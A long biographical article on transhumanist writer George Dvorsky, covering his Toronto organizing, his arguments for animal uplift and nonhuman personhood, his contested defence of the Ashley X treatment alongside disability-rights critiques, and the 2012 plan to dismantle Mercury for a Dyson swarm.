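# George Dvorsky: from Toronto transhumanist organizer to Gizmodo science journalist

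## Transhumanism in Toronto: the blog, the association and the 2004 conference

George Dvorsky is a Canadian writer who was an organizer and advocate in the transhumanist movement for about ten years before he became a science journalist. In 2002 he and Simon Smith founded the Toronto Transhumanist Association (TTA), and he became an editor at Smith's online magazine, Betterhumans. In 2004 he ran the movement's annual international conference, joined the board of its worldwide membership body and helped found a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He later campaigned for animal rights on the institute's behalf. The science and science fiction site io9 hired him in 2012, the year he published a plan to dismantle the planet Mercury and build solar collectors from it. He later wrote for Gizmodo, where by 2022 he mostly covered spaceflight.

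### The movement around 2000

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan, intelligence and other capacities far beyond present limits, and the movement that promotes this view. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a being so changed that it no longer counts as human in the present sense. They discuss genetic engineering, implants, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and uploading (moving a mind into a computer), among other means. Many also expect a Singularity, the moment when greater-than-human intelligence appears and makes the future hard to foresee.

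The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organized movement formed only with the arrival of the internet. James Hughes, an American sociologist and bioethicist, became Dvorsky's closest ally in the movement. He told Dvorsky for a 2022 Gizmodo essay that email lists, and later websites and blogs, first allowed scattered enthusiasts to find one another.

The two most important transhumanist organizations were Max More's Extropy Institute, which came first, and the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998. The Extropy Institute's members, the Extropians, leaned libertarian. According to *No death, please, I'm bionic*, NOW Toronto's report on the 2004 conference, they liked the phrase "spontaneous order" and wanted science to try everything and the market to sort out the results. Bostrom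 told the newspaper that he wanted the subject to become "more academically respectable". The WTA adopted a long list of frequently asked questions as its common statement in 2001, and it thanked Dvorsky, among many others, for comments on the second version.

A social democratic wing formed around Hughes within the WTA. Its members wanted governments to regulate enhancement and keep it open to everyone, a position they called democratic transhumanism and later technoprogressivism. The two camps disagreed about the state but did not split into hostile organizations. In September 2002 the WTA's members voted to make More an honorary vice chair, as Hughes reported in *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002*. Dvorsky's views were closer to Hughes's, and in a 2006 blog post, *Leadership changes at the WTA*, he thanked Hughes for helping to get the Toronto association "up and running".

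### Why he joined

Dvorsky explained his conversion to transhumanism in the 2022 essay. He had been a regular churchgoer until September 11, 2001. The attacks left him "spiritually and existentially lost", and he has not entered a church since, apart from the occasional wedding or baptism. He went back to science and philosophy, took up secular Buddhism and meditation, and came to futurism and then transhumanism. He saw transhumanism as the logical next step in evolution, directed by humans instead of natural selection. As a new Buddhist, he also cared that it might remove a great deal of suffering by ending disease, mental disorders and the damage of ageing.

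Dvorsky thought the passage to a posthuman state was both desirable and inevitable, but he also saw in it "the potential for tremendous harm". Someone who believes the change will come regardless has little reason to object from outside, but can still try to influence how it comes. So he decided, "perhaps vaingloriously", to get involved and steer the movement away from the kind of society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which breeds its citizens to order.

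This recollection dates from twenty years later, and the older documents support some parts of it better than others. When NOW Toronto asked Dvorsky and Smith in 2004 how they had become transhumanists, both described restless periods of trying out futurism, Eastern philosophies, left-leaning politics and secular humanism. That is consistent with the Buddhism in the later account, but the newspaper mentioned neither the church nor the attacks. In the TTA's founding announcement, which Dvorsky circulated as *TTA Press Release* (2002), he talked about technology's power to "alleviate misery and suffering", while Smith warned that "ignorance and inaction" grow riskier as technology grows stronger. Dvorsky's wish to relieve suffering is therefore documented from the first weeks, but the best early evidence of his wish to prevent harm is what he said about regulation two years later.

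Dvorsky listed his blog, Sentient Developments, as his first step. He gave no launch date, but he put the site's address under his name in *TTA Sep. 26 Meeting Review* (2002), so the blog is at least as old as September 26, 2002. By 2006 he was using it for movement news, commentary on the day's headlines, and reprints of columns he had written elsewhere. That year he added the *Sentient Developments Podcast* (2006), which reached 24 episodes by 2012. He advertised it as "transhumanist perspectives on science, philosophy, ethics, and the future of intelligent life". *New audiocast* (2006) announced an early recording in which he interviewed Smith about cryonics, life extension and transhumanist culture.

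### Seven people on King Street

The TTA first met on August 21, 2002, in the meeting room of a web development firm on King Street East. Seven people came, and at least five more had hoped to. They talked almost without a break from seven until eleven in the evening, according to *Toronto Transhumanist Association* (2002), Dvorsky's summary for an email list. Smith was president and Dvorsky vice-president. The philosopher Mark Walker, who also attended, sat on the board of the WTA, the parent body. He wanted no administrative duties but agreed to act as go-between for the two groups.

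After digressions on transhumanist music and the cryonics industry, the group went through a draft list of objectives, approved all but two and left those two for later. Objective 5 was to help people in Greater Toronto adapt to, understand and apply advanced technologies, which some of those present thought far too broad. Objective 8 was to put the WTA's principles into practice, and most wanted to strike it out because a WTA chapter was bound to do that anyway.

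The members also wanted different things from the club. Some came for discussion and company, others for public events, others again for advocacy. They settled this by agreeing to at least three meetings a month, keeping administration apart from the rest, and letting any member organize a meeting without obliging the others to attend. Walker argued against charging a fee until the association had more members and more to offer them, so they did without a treasurer. (Someone did propose a bake sale of "gateway transhumanist cookies", or THCs.)

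Their plans for the press were much more definite. Toronto had three major newspapers and the headquarters of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), and Smith had worked in journalism. The TTA planned to prepare a package for technology reporters and offer itself as a single source of story ideas, resources and opinions. This was sensible for such a small group, since reporters looking for a quotation do not ask how many members a group has. The September 3 announcement gave no attendance figure for the first meeting, but described "a diverse array of attendees", from cryonics authorities to electronic musicians.

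Nineteen days later Hughes repeated the sentence about the diverse array almost word for word in the WTA's newsletter, and called Toronto one of the association's "most active and organized chapters". The chapter was one month old, and Hughes was evidently working from its press release. But Toronto had already done what he wanted of every chapter. In the same issue he urged chapters to advertise their meetings and send out press releases, because the conservative magazine *National Review* had just published an essay by the activist Wesley J. Smith describing transhumanists as the next great threat to human dignity.

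At an early meeting on September 2, members discussed the Singularity over Indian food. On September 26, twelve of them heard Walker speak on "Transhumanism as Platonism" in a vegetarian restaurant and stayed until the staff made them leave at closing time. Dvorsky recalled in 2022 that Dmitry Buterin, whose son Vitalik later co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also used to attend meetings.

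Later biographies, including the IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013) and the speaker's biography at World Transformed, call Dvorsky the TTA's co-founder and president without mentioning that he was vice-president first. This is misleading about the association's early years. He still signed himself vice-president on September 26, 2002, and was president by November 2007, when the TTA appointed Justin Trottier as acting executive director to run its operations. He took over from Smith sometime between those dates. The association no longer existed when he wrote about it in 2022.

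### Betterhumans

The association shared its leaders with Betterhumans, a Toronto web magazine about technology and human enhancement. Smith was the magazine's founder and editor-in-chief, and Dvorsky had an email address there by September 2002. Sources differ on Dvorsky's title. He was "assistant editor" from the launch according to the IEET (2007), "deputy editor" in his own 2022 account, and "executive editor" in Fandom's wiki biography, *George Dvorsky*. The first two titles both place him second to Smith. The IEET's version seems more reliable, since a colleague and fellow columnist wrote it while the magazine was still running. NOW Toronto credited Dvorsky and Smith jointly with starting the magazine in a 2004 article, but the IEET named Smith alone as its founder.

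Betterhumans gave the social democratic wing a regular outlet. Hughes wrote a column every two weeks from 2003 to 2005 and used the material in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. Dale Carrico and Russell Blackford, both later fellows of the IEET, also wrote columns. The magazine staged events as well. Dvorsky's *Leading Bioethicists to "Debate the Future" in Toronto* (2003) announced a public debate for August 29, 2003, in a University of Toronto auditorium, timed to attract visitors to the World Science Fiction Convention. Hughes was to debate Margaret Somerville, the founding director of McGill University's Centre for Medicine, Ethics and Law, on genetic engineering, cloning, life extension and nanotechnology. Tickets cost 20 Canadian dollars in advance. When Smith returned to university to study the history and philosophy of science, the magazine became more like a community blog. Its columnists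 relaunched it in April 2007, but the relaunched version has also closed.

### TransVision 2004

The WTA held its annual conference, TransVision, in the same auditorium in August 2004. Dvorsky organized it with Smith's help. The previous year's meeting, at Yale, had brought in established bioethicists. Dvorsky wanted to reach artists and the wider culture, so he chose the theme "Art and Life in the Posthuman Era" and obtained sponsorship from the university's McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology.

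Steve Mann, a Toronto engineering professor who had worn computers of his own design for decades, opened the conference. He showed the view from his camera on a giant screen and argued that people under surveillance should film their watchers, a practice he calls sousveillance. On the Saturday night, the Australian performance artist Stelarc stood before a huge animated copy of his head, which ran on the chatbot program ALICE and answered the audience's questions.

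Bailey reported in *The Transhumans Are Coming!* (2004), for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, that the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey gave even odds of effectively reversing ageing within 25 years. Walker proposed that parents might screen embryos for genes that dispose people to honesty and care for others. Some listeners disliked the idea, and one objected that it would take away the child's free will.

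Estimates of the conference's attendance vary. NOW Toronto described a gathering of 100, Bailey counted "some 125" and the Catholic magazine America (2004) "some 150". Dvorsky's own column, *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence* (2004), largely explains the differences. He wrote that about 125 people registered, including journalists, which matches Bailey's figure, and that about 50 more came only for Mann and Stelarc. He put the audience at Stelarc's performance, the fullest session, at about 150, which matches America's figure. Ordinary sessions were much emptier. Shannon Larratt, who ran the body modification site BME and came at the invitation of Betterhumans, wrote in BME's *TransVision 2004 Coverage PART ONE* that many of the talks he attended had fewer than twenty listeners.

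Dvorsky had worked on the event for a year, and in the column he called the attendance "quite disheartening." He watched Stelarc from the back row and imagined that each empty seat belonged to someone at home watching reality television. "It's their loss," he told himself. He concluded that the movement was maturing but could not get the public to notice. He argued that publicity was not the problem, because the conference had appeared in *Wired*'s event calendar and in local listings, the *Toronto Star* had run an article, and a local radio station had broadcast an interview with Mann the day before.

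Larratt blamed the organizers and the speakers. He called the conference "utterly unpromoted", which Dvorsky's list disproves, but he also reported that the website gave neither an address nor the name of the building, and that he had to search for the place. That omission could easily have kept away the curious Torontonians Dvorsky missed, though it would hardly have stopped a speaker flying in from Europe. Larratt also thought that transhumanists presented their ideas without charm and congratulated one another when they should have been criticizing weak talks. Dvorsky quoted friendly passages from Larratt's report twice in his column but left out the complaints.

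About 20 journalists attended the 2004 conference, perhaps one in six of those who registered, and a CBC crew filmed a documentary. The August 2002 plan to become the media's contact point had therefore worked better than the effort to attract the public.

### What he told the reporter

Dvorsky gave the fullest statement of his politics from these years to one of those journalists, from NOW Toronto. The reporter wrote that environmentalists, bioethicists and religious people accuse transhumanists of interfering with nature, playing God and ignoring the warnings in novels such as *Brave New World* and Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*. Dvorsky replied that leaving evolution alone would be "unethical" and "barbaric" because nature "works in a very cruel way". He hoped for a "post-Darwinian phase" in which natural selection no longer governs people.

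The reply works against anyone who thinks natural processes deserve deference simply because they are natural. Selection operates through early death and failure to reproduce, and medicine already interferes with it. But the complaint in the novels is about who would do the redesigning and in whose interest, and the cruelty of nature has no bearing on that. Critics outside the conference raised the same concern under the name of eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Advocates for transhuman* argued that transhumanists and the old eugenicists "share an obsession" with using genetic and reproductive technology to make superior people, even where transhumanists reject compulsion. Smith told the newspaper that the word "eugenics" was "tainted", though others at the conference wanted to reclaim it. The WTA had already had to disown a man calling himself Marcus Eugenicus in 2002, after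 he posted links to racialist groups on its web ring.

Dvorsky's view on who decides has to be inferred from what he said about law. Canada's Parliament had passed Bill C-6, the Assisted Human Reproduction Act, that March. It banned every form of human cloning, along with choosing a child's sex and creating human-animal hybrids. The ban covered therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells that match a patient. Britain and South Korea allowed this procedure. Dvorsky thought the act went too far. He called himself a "bio-libertarian to some degree" and said he was "very troubled" by how large a part the government still played in people's lives.

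Yet he also favoured careful regulation of cloning science to prevent abuses, and hoped that future governments would serve citizens and not corporations. The two positions are compatible if the state supervises research without prohibiting it, which was roughly the view of Hughes's wing of the movement. He did not say which uses of cloning would count as abuses or who should decide. He believed that humanity would need world democracy before it could truly evolve. His right-leaning fellow transhumanists would have hated the idea, but the reporter noticed that he spoke of them with "a kind of collegial tolerance".

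## Board member and advocate: the case for animal persons

### His board seats

Dvorsky joined the WTA's board in 2004, the year he ran its conference, and served until 2006, according to his blog post *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009). He wrote the post when he stood for a second term, by which time the association had renamed itself Humanity+. Members elected him in January 2009 to a seat for 2009 and 2010, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009), though some biographies date the term from 2008 to 2010. He left halfway through it. On January 8, 2010, the IEET (2010) announced that he, Bostrom, Hughes and Mike Treder were stepping down "after eight years of service". The board was eight years old, but Dvorsky had served on it for about three years in all.

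He has stayed much longer with the IEET, which Bostrom and Hughes founded in 2004 with Dvorsky among its first members. He was on its board by January 2009 and chair by January 2013. He called himself chair in his 2022 Gizmodo essay, and the IEET's *Board of Directors* page still listed him as chair in August 2026, though the page is undated and may be out of date. In 2009 his day job was director of operations at Commune Media, a marketing firm.

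Dvorsky has also served on the advisory council of METI International, which studies how to send messages to extraterrestrials. In Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), a contributor who worried about such messages was surprised to find Dvorsky and other people they admired listed on the group's website. The contributor took the list as a sign that these people favoured transmitting, but a seat on an advisory council is weak evidence of that.

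### What the institute was for

Hughes resigned as executive director of the WTA in 2006 to put more effort into the IEET, which he saw as a think tank that could complement the WTA's activism. According to a notice on Dvorsky's blog that November, the institute aimed to promote public policies that spread the benefits of innovation and reduce its risks. It published the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and its staff and thirteen fellows wrote papers, held conferences and gave interviews.

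Dvorsky shared the technoprogressive wish to make enhancement available to everyone, and asked who "everyone" includes. If some animals are persons, a rule of equal access for persons covers them too. In arguing for biological uplift, the use of technology to raise animals' intelligence, he was largely trying to work out what this implies.

### "All Together Now"

Dvorsky presented the case in May 2006 at an IEET conference on human enhancement and human rights at Stanford University. In *All Together Now* (Dvorsky, 2006), he first argues from history that more advanced societies tend to draw others along with them, and he expects the same to happen to animals. His examples include the European colonization of the Americas, which he calls traumatic while still asking in what ways it succeeded, and the Nukak Makú, nomads of the Colombian forest. Nearly 80 of the Nukak left the jungle in May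 2006 and asked to stay, and one told reporters that they "could not be happier".

He then turns to eight bonobos in Iowa, whom researchers had housed in an 18-room building with a kitchen, a television and touch screens showing more than 250 symbols. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that they would ever master syntax or think about the past and future. Dvorsky thought this showed how far culture could take bonobos without changes to their biology.

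The colonial comparison weakens the paper's case, because colonizers also described what they did as improvement. But Dvorsky says explicitly that a historical tendency does not make uplift right, and he makes the moral argument separately.

1. Personhood depends on mental capacities and not on species. Great apes show self-awareness, emotion, empathy and some capacity for language, so they have a claim to it.
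2. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or psychological leanings. Dvorsky adds species to the list of things they do not know.
3. Rawls thought such people would play safe and choose the arrangement under which the worst-off do best. Dvorsky thinks that being born an ape, elephant or dolphin amid an advanced human civilization could well be the worst outcome.
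4. Rawls also held that a just society distributes "primary goods", such as liberties and opportunities, which people need whatever else they want. Animals lack the reasoning and language to take part in society, and at present nobody can give them these. Once uplift technology exists, somebody can, and access to it becomes a primary good.
5. Keeping the technology for humans would then be an injustice to those who lost what he calls the "species lottery". He describes enhancing only ourselves as "unethical, negligent and even hypocritical".

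The duty therefore covers only "highly sapient" animals, and only once the technology is available. Dvorsky expected the technology later this century, and noted that animals might get it before people do, because researchers would probably test enhancements on them first. Three years later, in *What is "Uplift?"*, Dvorsky (2009) put the conclusion more mildly, summing up his argument as a reason to "strongly consider" including animals in a postbiological future.

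Step 4 is the hardest to accept. Even if an ape is a member of society and among its worst-off, justice might require us to give it land, safety and food, and leave its brain alone. Dvorsky mentions critics who similarly argue that a just society would let humans be happy as humans and animals be happy as animals. He replies that persons cannot live a just life while primary goods are unequally shared, but a bonobo in a well-protected forest has no obvious use for political participation.

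Hughes has a better argument for the same conclusion. In Vice's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*, he asks whether humans owe neighbouring species enough cognition to escape "this custodial relationship with humanity". His argument depends only on the fact that humans decide whether the apes' forest survives, so people can accept it without thinking that an ape's life is poor. But enforceable legal rights would remove part of that dependence on humans without altering any animals.

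### Consent, intelligence and harm

Animals cannot agree to uplift because nobody could explain it to them. Dvorsky compares this to genetic changes in unborn children, where others must decide by proxy. He uses the veil of ignorance to argue that a nonhuman that took part in the choice as a "free and rational" agent would want the same protections as everyone else, so we may assume that it consents.

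This argument does not work as it stands, because the imagined agent already has the reasoning powers that uplift is supposed to provide. We learn what a rational being would want if it risked becoming a dolphin, but not what a dolphin wants.

Dvorsky also makes a more practical suggestion, "uplift sampling", in which scientists would uplift a few animals and ask them whether the change was desirable. This applies the standard he used for the Nukak, whose opinion he valued because they had lived both ways. It also depends on his answer to the objection that uplift would destroy the original animal and replace it with a new person. He concedes that the result would be, in effect, a new person, but says that continuous memory would preserve a sense of self, much as an adult remembers childhood. If he is right, an uplifted ape could compare its two lives from memory. But preferring the new life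 wouldn't show that the old one was bad, just as few adults want to be children again even if their childhoods were good. Scientists also couldn't obtain consent from the first subjects, who would be their only source of evidence.

Other critics accuse Dvorsky of treating human intelligence as the measure of a good life. He answers that uplift would not turn animals into humans, and that transhumanists want humans to outgrow their present form as well. He calls the position "intellicentric and even quasi-perfectionist", meaning that it ranks lives partly by intelligence. His reply addresses the charge of favouring humans but openly accepts the assumption about intelligence, which was the more serious complaint. First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) asked how uplift would benefit the animals, let alone an entire species, and whether anyone seriously meant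 to uplift "countless millions". Uplifting only a few would avoid the problem of numbers but might leave them without a society of their own kind.

The experiments themselves could also do great harm. The philosopher Thomas Baldwin proposed a "Great Ape Test" for research that puts human material into animals. Under this test, scientists should hold off if modified monkeys began to acquire abilities like those of chimpanzees. Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris*, a blog post critical of uplift, presented this proposal alongside Dvorsky's reply, in which he disagreed with Baldwin but said he was "just as concerned as anyone about the potential for abuse".

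In the 2006 paper, Dvorsky most feared that someone might deliberately engineer animals for dangerous labour or the sex trade and make them incapable of minding it, producing what he called "happy slaves". He wanted the law to forbid any change that deliberately limits an animal's mind or body, to recognize suitable animals as persons, and to allow uplift only under safe and monitored conditions. This follows the technoprogressive pattern of regulating a technology instead of banning it.

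These rules would protect animals from a cruel or greedy experimenter much better than from a kind one whose first attempts go wrong. Dvorsky left the practical questions out of the paper and admitted that some might be intractable enough to end the project. First Things reported that Hughes thought the risks to animals might be worth it in the long run. But Dvorsky argues that these animals are persons, and research ethics does not let anyone impose such risks on human subjects who cannot consent when only later generations would benefit.

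### The Rights of Non-Human Persons program

The IEET launched its Rights of Non-Human Persons program on February 11, 2011, with Dvorsky as its head. In its announcement, the IEET (2011) identified great apes, whales and dolphins, elephants and parrots as having the traits of a person, including self-awareness, intentionality, creativity and symbolic communication. It sought liberty for them and protection from experiments, torture, slavery, unjustified captivity and "the threat of unnatural death". It wanted them to live in their natural habitats or, where that was impossible, in the best available captivity, such as a sanctuary. The IEET planned to refine the definition of a person, support research in neuroscience, persuade the public, and supply evidence to like-minded groups.

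The mission statement did not mention uplift, and the two causes are hard to combine because a right to be free from experimentation would protect the apes and dolphins that an uplift program would need. Dvorsky could answer that uplift would be a treatment given for the animal's own good, but he would then have to defend consent by proxy again, this time for a real animal.

Both animal-rights advocates and people who believe in a special human status criticized the program. The advocates objected that it would leave other sentient animals as property, replace one hierarchy with another, and encourage experiments on species outside the list. Dvorsky replied on the IEET's website in May 2011. He denied that the program would encourage such experiments, and said that every creature capable of suffering needs protection. He accepted the hierarchy, arguing that animals differ in their capacity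 to suffer and that the listed species are probably more prone to emotional and existential distress. He also argued that personhood comes in degrees, so the list would grow, perhaps even to include advanced artificial intelligence. He said earlier strategies to win animals meaningful legal protection had "utterly and completely failed", and offered a "baby-steps approach" instead.

By that practical test, the program has achieved little. The IEET and other groups held a conference on nonhuman personhood at Yale in December 2013, but the program is not known to have changed any law. The best-known political success came before the program and was the work of others. On June 25, 2008, a Spanish parliamentary committee backed the Great Ape Project, Peter Singer's campaign for the rights of apes. Project Syndicate's *The Rights of Apes and Humans* (2008) called the vote historic. Dvorsky had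 cited the Spanish initiative in 2006 and predicted that other countries would probably follow.

The main attempt in American courts has also come from a separate organization, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues for the liberty of individual captive animals. Its lawsuits had all failed by April 2018, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2018), although two of the chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, had moved to a sanctuary. In July 2026 the Nonhuman Rights Project's *A unique and vital mission* still described humans as the only animals with "legally recognized and enforceable rights". Dvorsky's incremental strategy has so far not outperformed the strategies he criticized, though it may still be the right one.

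### The Ashley treatment

A theory that ties moral standing to mental capacity has consequences for humans too, and Dvorsky publicly drew some of them. Doctors in Seattle had given a severely disabled six-year-old girl, known as Ashley X, large doses of estrogen to stop her growth, and had removed her uterus and breast tissue. She could not sit up or roll over, and her doctors did not expect her to develop mentally beyond the level of a three-month-old. Her parents feared that she would become too big to lift or take on outings, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Parents defend decision to keep disabled girl small*.

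Dvorsky defended them in *Helping families care for the helpless* (2006). He wrote that he had first reacted negatively because any limit deliberately imposed on a person alarmed him. He changed his mind because the treatment would let her family go on caring for her, and he expected her to be better off with them than with strangers. He answered the objection that it violated her dignity by arguing that "the girl lacks the cognitive capacity to experience any sense of ..." and that the treatment would give her a body closer to her mental state. He found the alternative, "a full-grown and fertile woman endowed with the mind of a baby", grotesque. He also wondered whether the case was a "wrongful birth", and noted a British medical college's call to consider euthanasia for severely disabled newborns.

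The parents linked to the post when they published their own defence in January 2007. The *Guardian* and the BBC asked Dvorsky for interviews, and traffic to the IEET's website doubled, according to the IEET's *Ashley X's Parents Declare Treatment a Success* (2008). BioEdge, a bioethics news site, wrote that the parents had borrowed their argument about dignity from him.

In *Ashley X story hitting prime time* (2007), Dvorsky stood by the article but qualified its widely quoted sentence. He said he did not mean that it was acceptable to violate the dignity of anyone too impaired to notice. He granted that Ashley had "dignity of some kind", but argued that the concept meant nothing without cognitive capacity and that she would never regret her parents' decision. His emphasis also shifted. In November he had written that the estrogen was more for her parents than for her. In January he denied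 that convenience was the motive and listed benefits to Ashley, including fewer bedsores and an end to the threat of sexual abuse. The claim about abuse is too strong, since abusers also target children.

Disability-rights groups rejected the treatment and the reasoning behind it. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Modify the System, Not the Person* placed the case in a long history of discrimination justified as being for disabled people's "own good". As its title suggests, if a family cannot lift a grown daughter, society should change the help it offers and leave her body alone. The board of the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities agreed that keeping Ashley at home was a "worthy goal" and supported policies that help families do so, but called the procedures "unjustifiable non-therapy". The Joy of Autism's *The Ashley Treatment* (2007) quoted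 the board's statement and complained that defenders spoke of "quality of life" without understanding what it means to disabled people.

In *Bonsai Babies*, Cheryl McDonnell, a member of Women with Disabilities Australia, objected to the word "treatment" because it implies a medical need, and there was none. The procedures had left a woman of nearly 20 with a child's body when she should have had an adult's. This directly answers the idea that body and mind ought to match, because a disabled woman is still a woman, and her intellectual age is no reason to change her physical one. The columnist Jemima Lewis saw a wider prejudice. In *The moral line in medicine shifts once again*, she wrote that the parents seemed disturbed by the thought of their daughter reaching sexual maturity, and that people more readily see a disabled child as an angel than accept a disabled adult.

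American law requires a court to review the sterilization of someone who cannot consent. The hospital went ahead without this review and later expressed regret, according to *The Ashley Treatment* (2015), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. *The Ashley Treatment* also asks why the requirement covered only the sterilization and not the stunting of Ashley's growth.

Ashley's parents said in 2008 that they were satisfied, and they hoped other families would have the same option. She was then 4 feet 5 inches tall (135 cm) and weighed 63 pounds (29 kg). Her parents could judge better than anyone how much easier her care had become, but they couldn't tell from their experience whether hoists and paid help, the alternative disability groups wanted, would have done as well. In a 2012 update, DREDF warned that use of the treatment was rising.

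Dvorsky's point about regret is the weakest part of his defence, because it would excuse almost anything done painlessly to a person who cannot feel regret. His concern with suffering limits only what hurts Ashley. He had demanded more for animals in his uplift paper, six months before the first Ashley post. He condemned deliberately constraining a sentient being so that it could not take part in society, though he would presumably say that Ashley's illness had already ruled that out for her. But he had also suggested thinking of great apes as disabled humans so that people would feel a duty to accommodate them, and the disability groups were asking for that same accommodation for Ashley.

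## A plan to take Mercury apart: the 2012 Dyson sphere essay

On March 20, 2012, Dvorsky published a plan on Sentient Developments to take Mercury apart and build solar collectors from the pieces. Forbes, *Popular Science* and Vice covered it within weeks. *Let's destroy Mercury and build a Dyson sphere*, a post on the link blog Kottke.org, linked to both the essay and the Forbes attack on it.

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in a 1960 paper (Dvorsky dates it to 1959). He reasoned that a technological civilization that lasted long enough would eventually need all of its star's energy. In *How to build a Dyson sphere in five (relatively) easy steps*, Dvorsky (2012) argued that humans could start building one "in about 25 to 50 years" and finish the first phase a few decades later.

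### The swarm and the five steps

Science fiction often shows a Dyson sphere as a solid shell with people living on the inside. Dvorsky ruled this out because no material could bear the stress and the shell would drift out of place around the star. The video channel Kurzgesagt later cited his post on the dangers of a rigid sphere. Dvorsky instead proposed a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that each follow their own orbit. The first collectors produce power as soon as they are in place, and the builders can use it to make the rest.

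Dvorsky credited the plan to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has five steps: get energy, mine Mercury, get the material into orbit, make solar collectors, and extract energy. The builders then use the new energy for more mining and repeat the steps.

Mercury comes first because it is near the sun and rich in iron and oxygen, which builders could use as hematite, an iron oxide. Armstrong assumed that 51.9% of the planet's mass is usable, that a tenth of the energy spent on the surface goes into lifting material off it, and that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power. He allowed ten years to process and position each batch of material, and started with one square kilometre of collectors. Dvorsky wrote that, on these assumptions, four ten-year cycles would use up Mercury, and Venus would then take about a year. Going from one square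 kilometre to a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the sun takes about 55 doublings of the collector area, or one every nine months for forty years.

In one garbled figure, Dvorsky gives the swarm's "total surface area" as 245 grams per square metre, which is a density. The usable mass, 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms, would actually cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with about four kilograms per square metre.

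Dvorsky wrote only of "autonomous robots", but Armstrong's scheme needs robots that can also copy themselves. Space.com's *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* summarized a 2012 lecture in which Armstrong left all the construction to such robots.

Anders Sandberg, who has worked on these plans with Armstrong, explained why copying matters so much. Sandberg, in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, took a solar cell factory that makes about two million square metres a year and calculated that it would need 140 million billion years to cover a sphere at Earth's distance. A million such factories would still need 140 billion years. But if the collectors power machines that make more collectors, the area grows in proportion to what already exists. Let k be the power from one square metre of collector, and x the energy needed to lift and process the material for another. The time to get from a starting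 area A₀ to a finished area A is then

t = (x/k) ln(A/A₀)

With Sandberg's figures, a few hundred square metres of collectors grow into a complete sphere in 78 days. Because the time increases with the logarithm of the sphere's size, a sphere ten times as large would take less than four days more. These times account only for energy, whereas Sandberg and Armstrong allowed forty years for Mercury because they assumed a slow transport system.

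### The energy sum

Alex Knapp, who blogged for Forbes, asked the astronomer Phil Plait about the plan. Plait replied that dismantling Mercury would take 2 × 10³⁰ joules, and that Dvorsky "kinda glosses over that point". This was fair, since Dvorsky gave no figure for it. (Plait also put the energy at 100 billion times what the United States uses in a year, though 20 billion is closer.)

Knapp then calculated how long the collectors would take to recover that energy. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let's Solve the Energy Crisis* reported the results as 120 trillion years at the earliest stage and 174 years for a sphere that completely enclosed the sun. Knapp asked why anyone who already had that much energy would need a Dyson sphere.

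The second figure is badly wrong, and the sum is short enough to check.

1. The Earth is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres.
2. Sunlight at that distance delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so the whole sphere receives about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At one-third efficiency it yields about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts.
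3. Dividing 2 × 10³⁰ joules by 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts gives a little over 15,000 seconds, or about four hours.

Knapp's 174 years is too long by a factor of about 350,000. It would be right only if the sphere had an area of about 8 × 10¹¹ square kilometres, roughly an eighth of the sun's surface. The 120 trillion years is about right only for a single square kilometre of collectors. The blogger James Nicoll pointed out on April 4 that Knapp had seriously underestimated the area of a sphere.

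Greg Fish, who had debated Dvorsky on the programme *Skeptically Speaking*, found a different mistake. Fish's post on the dispute, *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* on World of Weird Things, explains that the builders don't need all 2 × 10³⁰ joules in advance, because the first collectors power a little mining, which provides material for more collectors. Knapp accepted in an update to the Forbes post that the plan worked this way but, by Fish's account, still judged it by the energy balance. Fish did not notice the error in the area and repeated the figure of 174 years.

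Others did too. Boyle's *Popular Science* article, *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*, gave the 174 years as the main reason to reject the plan. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* later gave the number instead as the time that dismantling Mercury could take.

### Machines, heat and dates

The corrected calculation shows only that a finished swarm would quickly collect as much energy as was used to build it. Nobody has built a machine that can land on Mercury, mine it, make solar collectors and copy itself, and the plan cannot start without one.

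Fish doubted that such machines could work unattended, since things go wrong in space and people are too far away to fix them. Fish also expected the project to cost tens of trillions of dollars just to start, at a time when the world's yearly output was about $65 trillion. Sandberg thinks cost overruns matter less here than in ordinary construction, because the hard part is designing the first replicator and the rest only need monitoring. Both could be right, since Fish was estimating the cost of starting the project and Sandberg was describing what happens once it works.

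Fish also argued that most of the power would be lost on its way to Earth, because a microwave beam spreads out and a beam strong enough to make up for this would be a weapon. This objection weakens the plan as a way to meet Earth's energy needs, but it matters much less for power used in space.

Waste heat is a problem wherever the energy is used. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper *Eternity in six hours* describes a similar scheme, which dismantles Mercury in 31 years to launch probes to other galaxies. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman pointed out that near the end of the process, a large share of the sun's output would reach one small planet. If all of it turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

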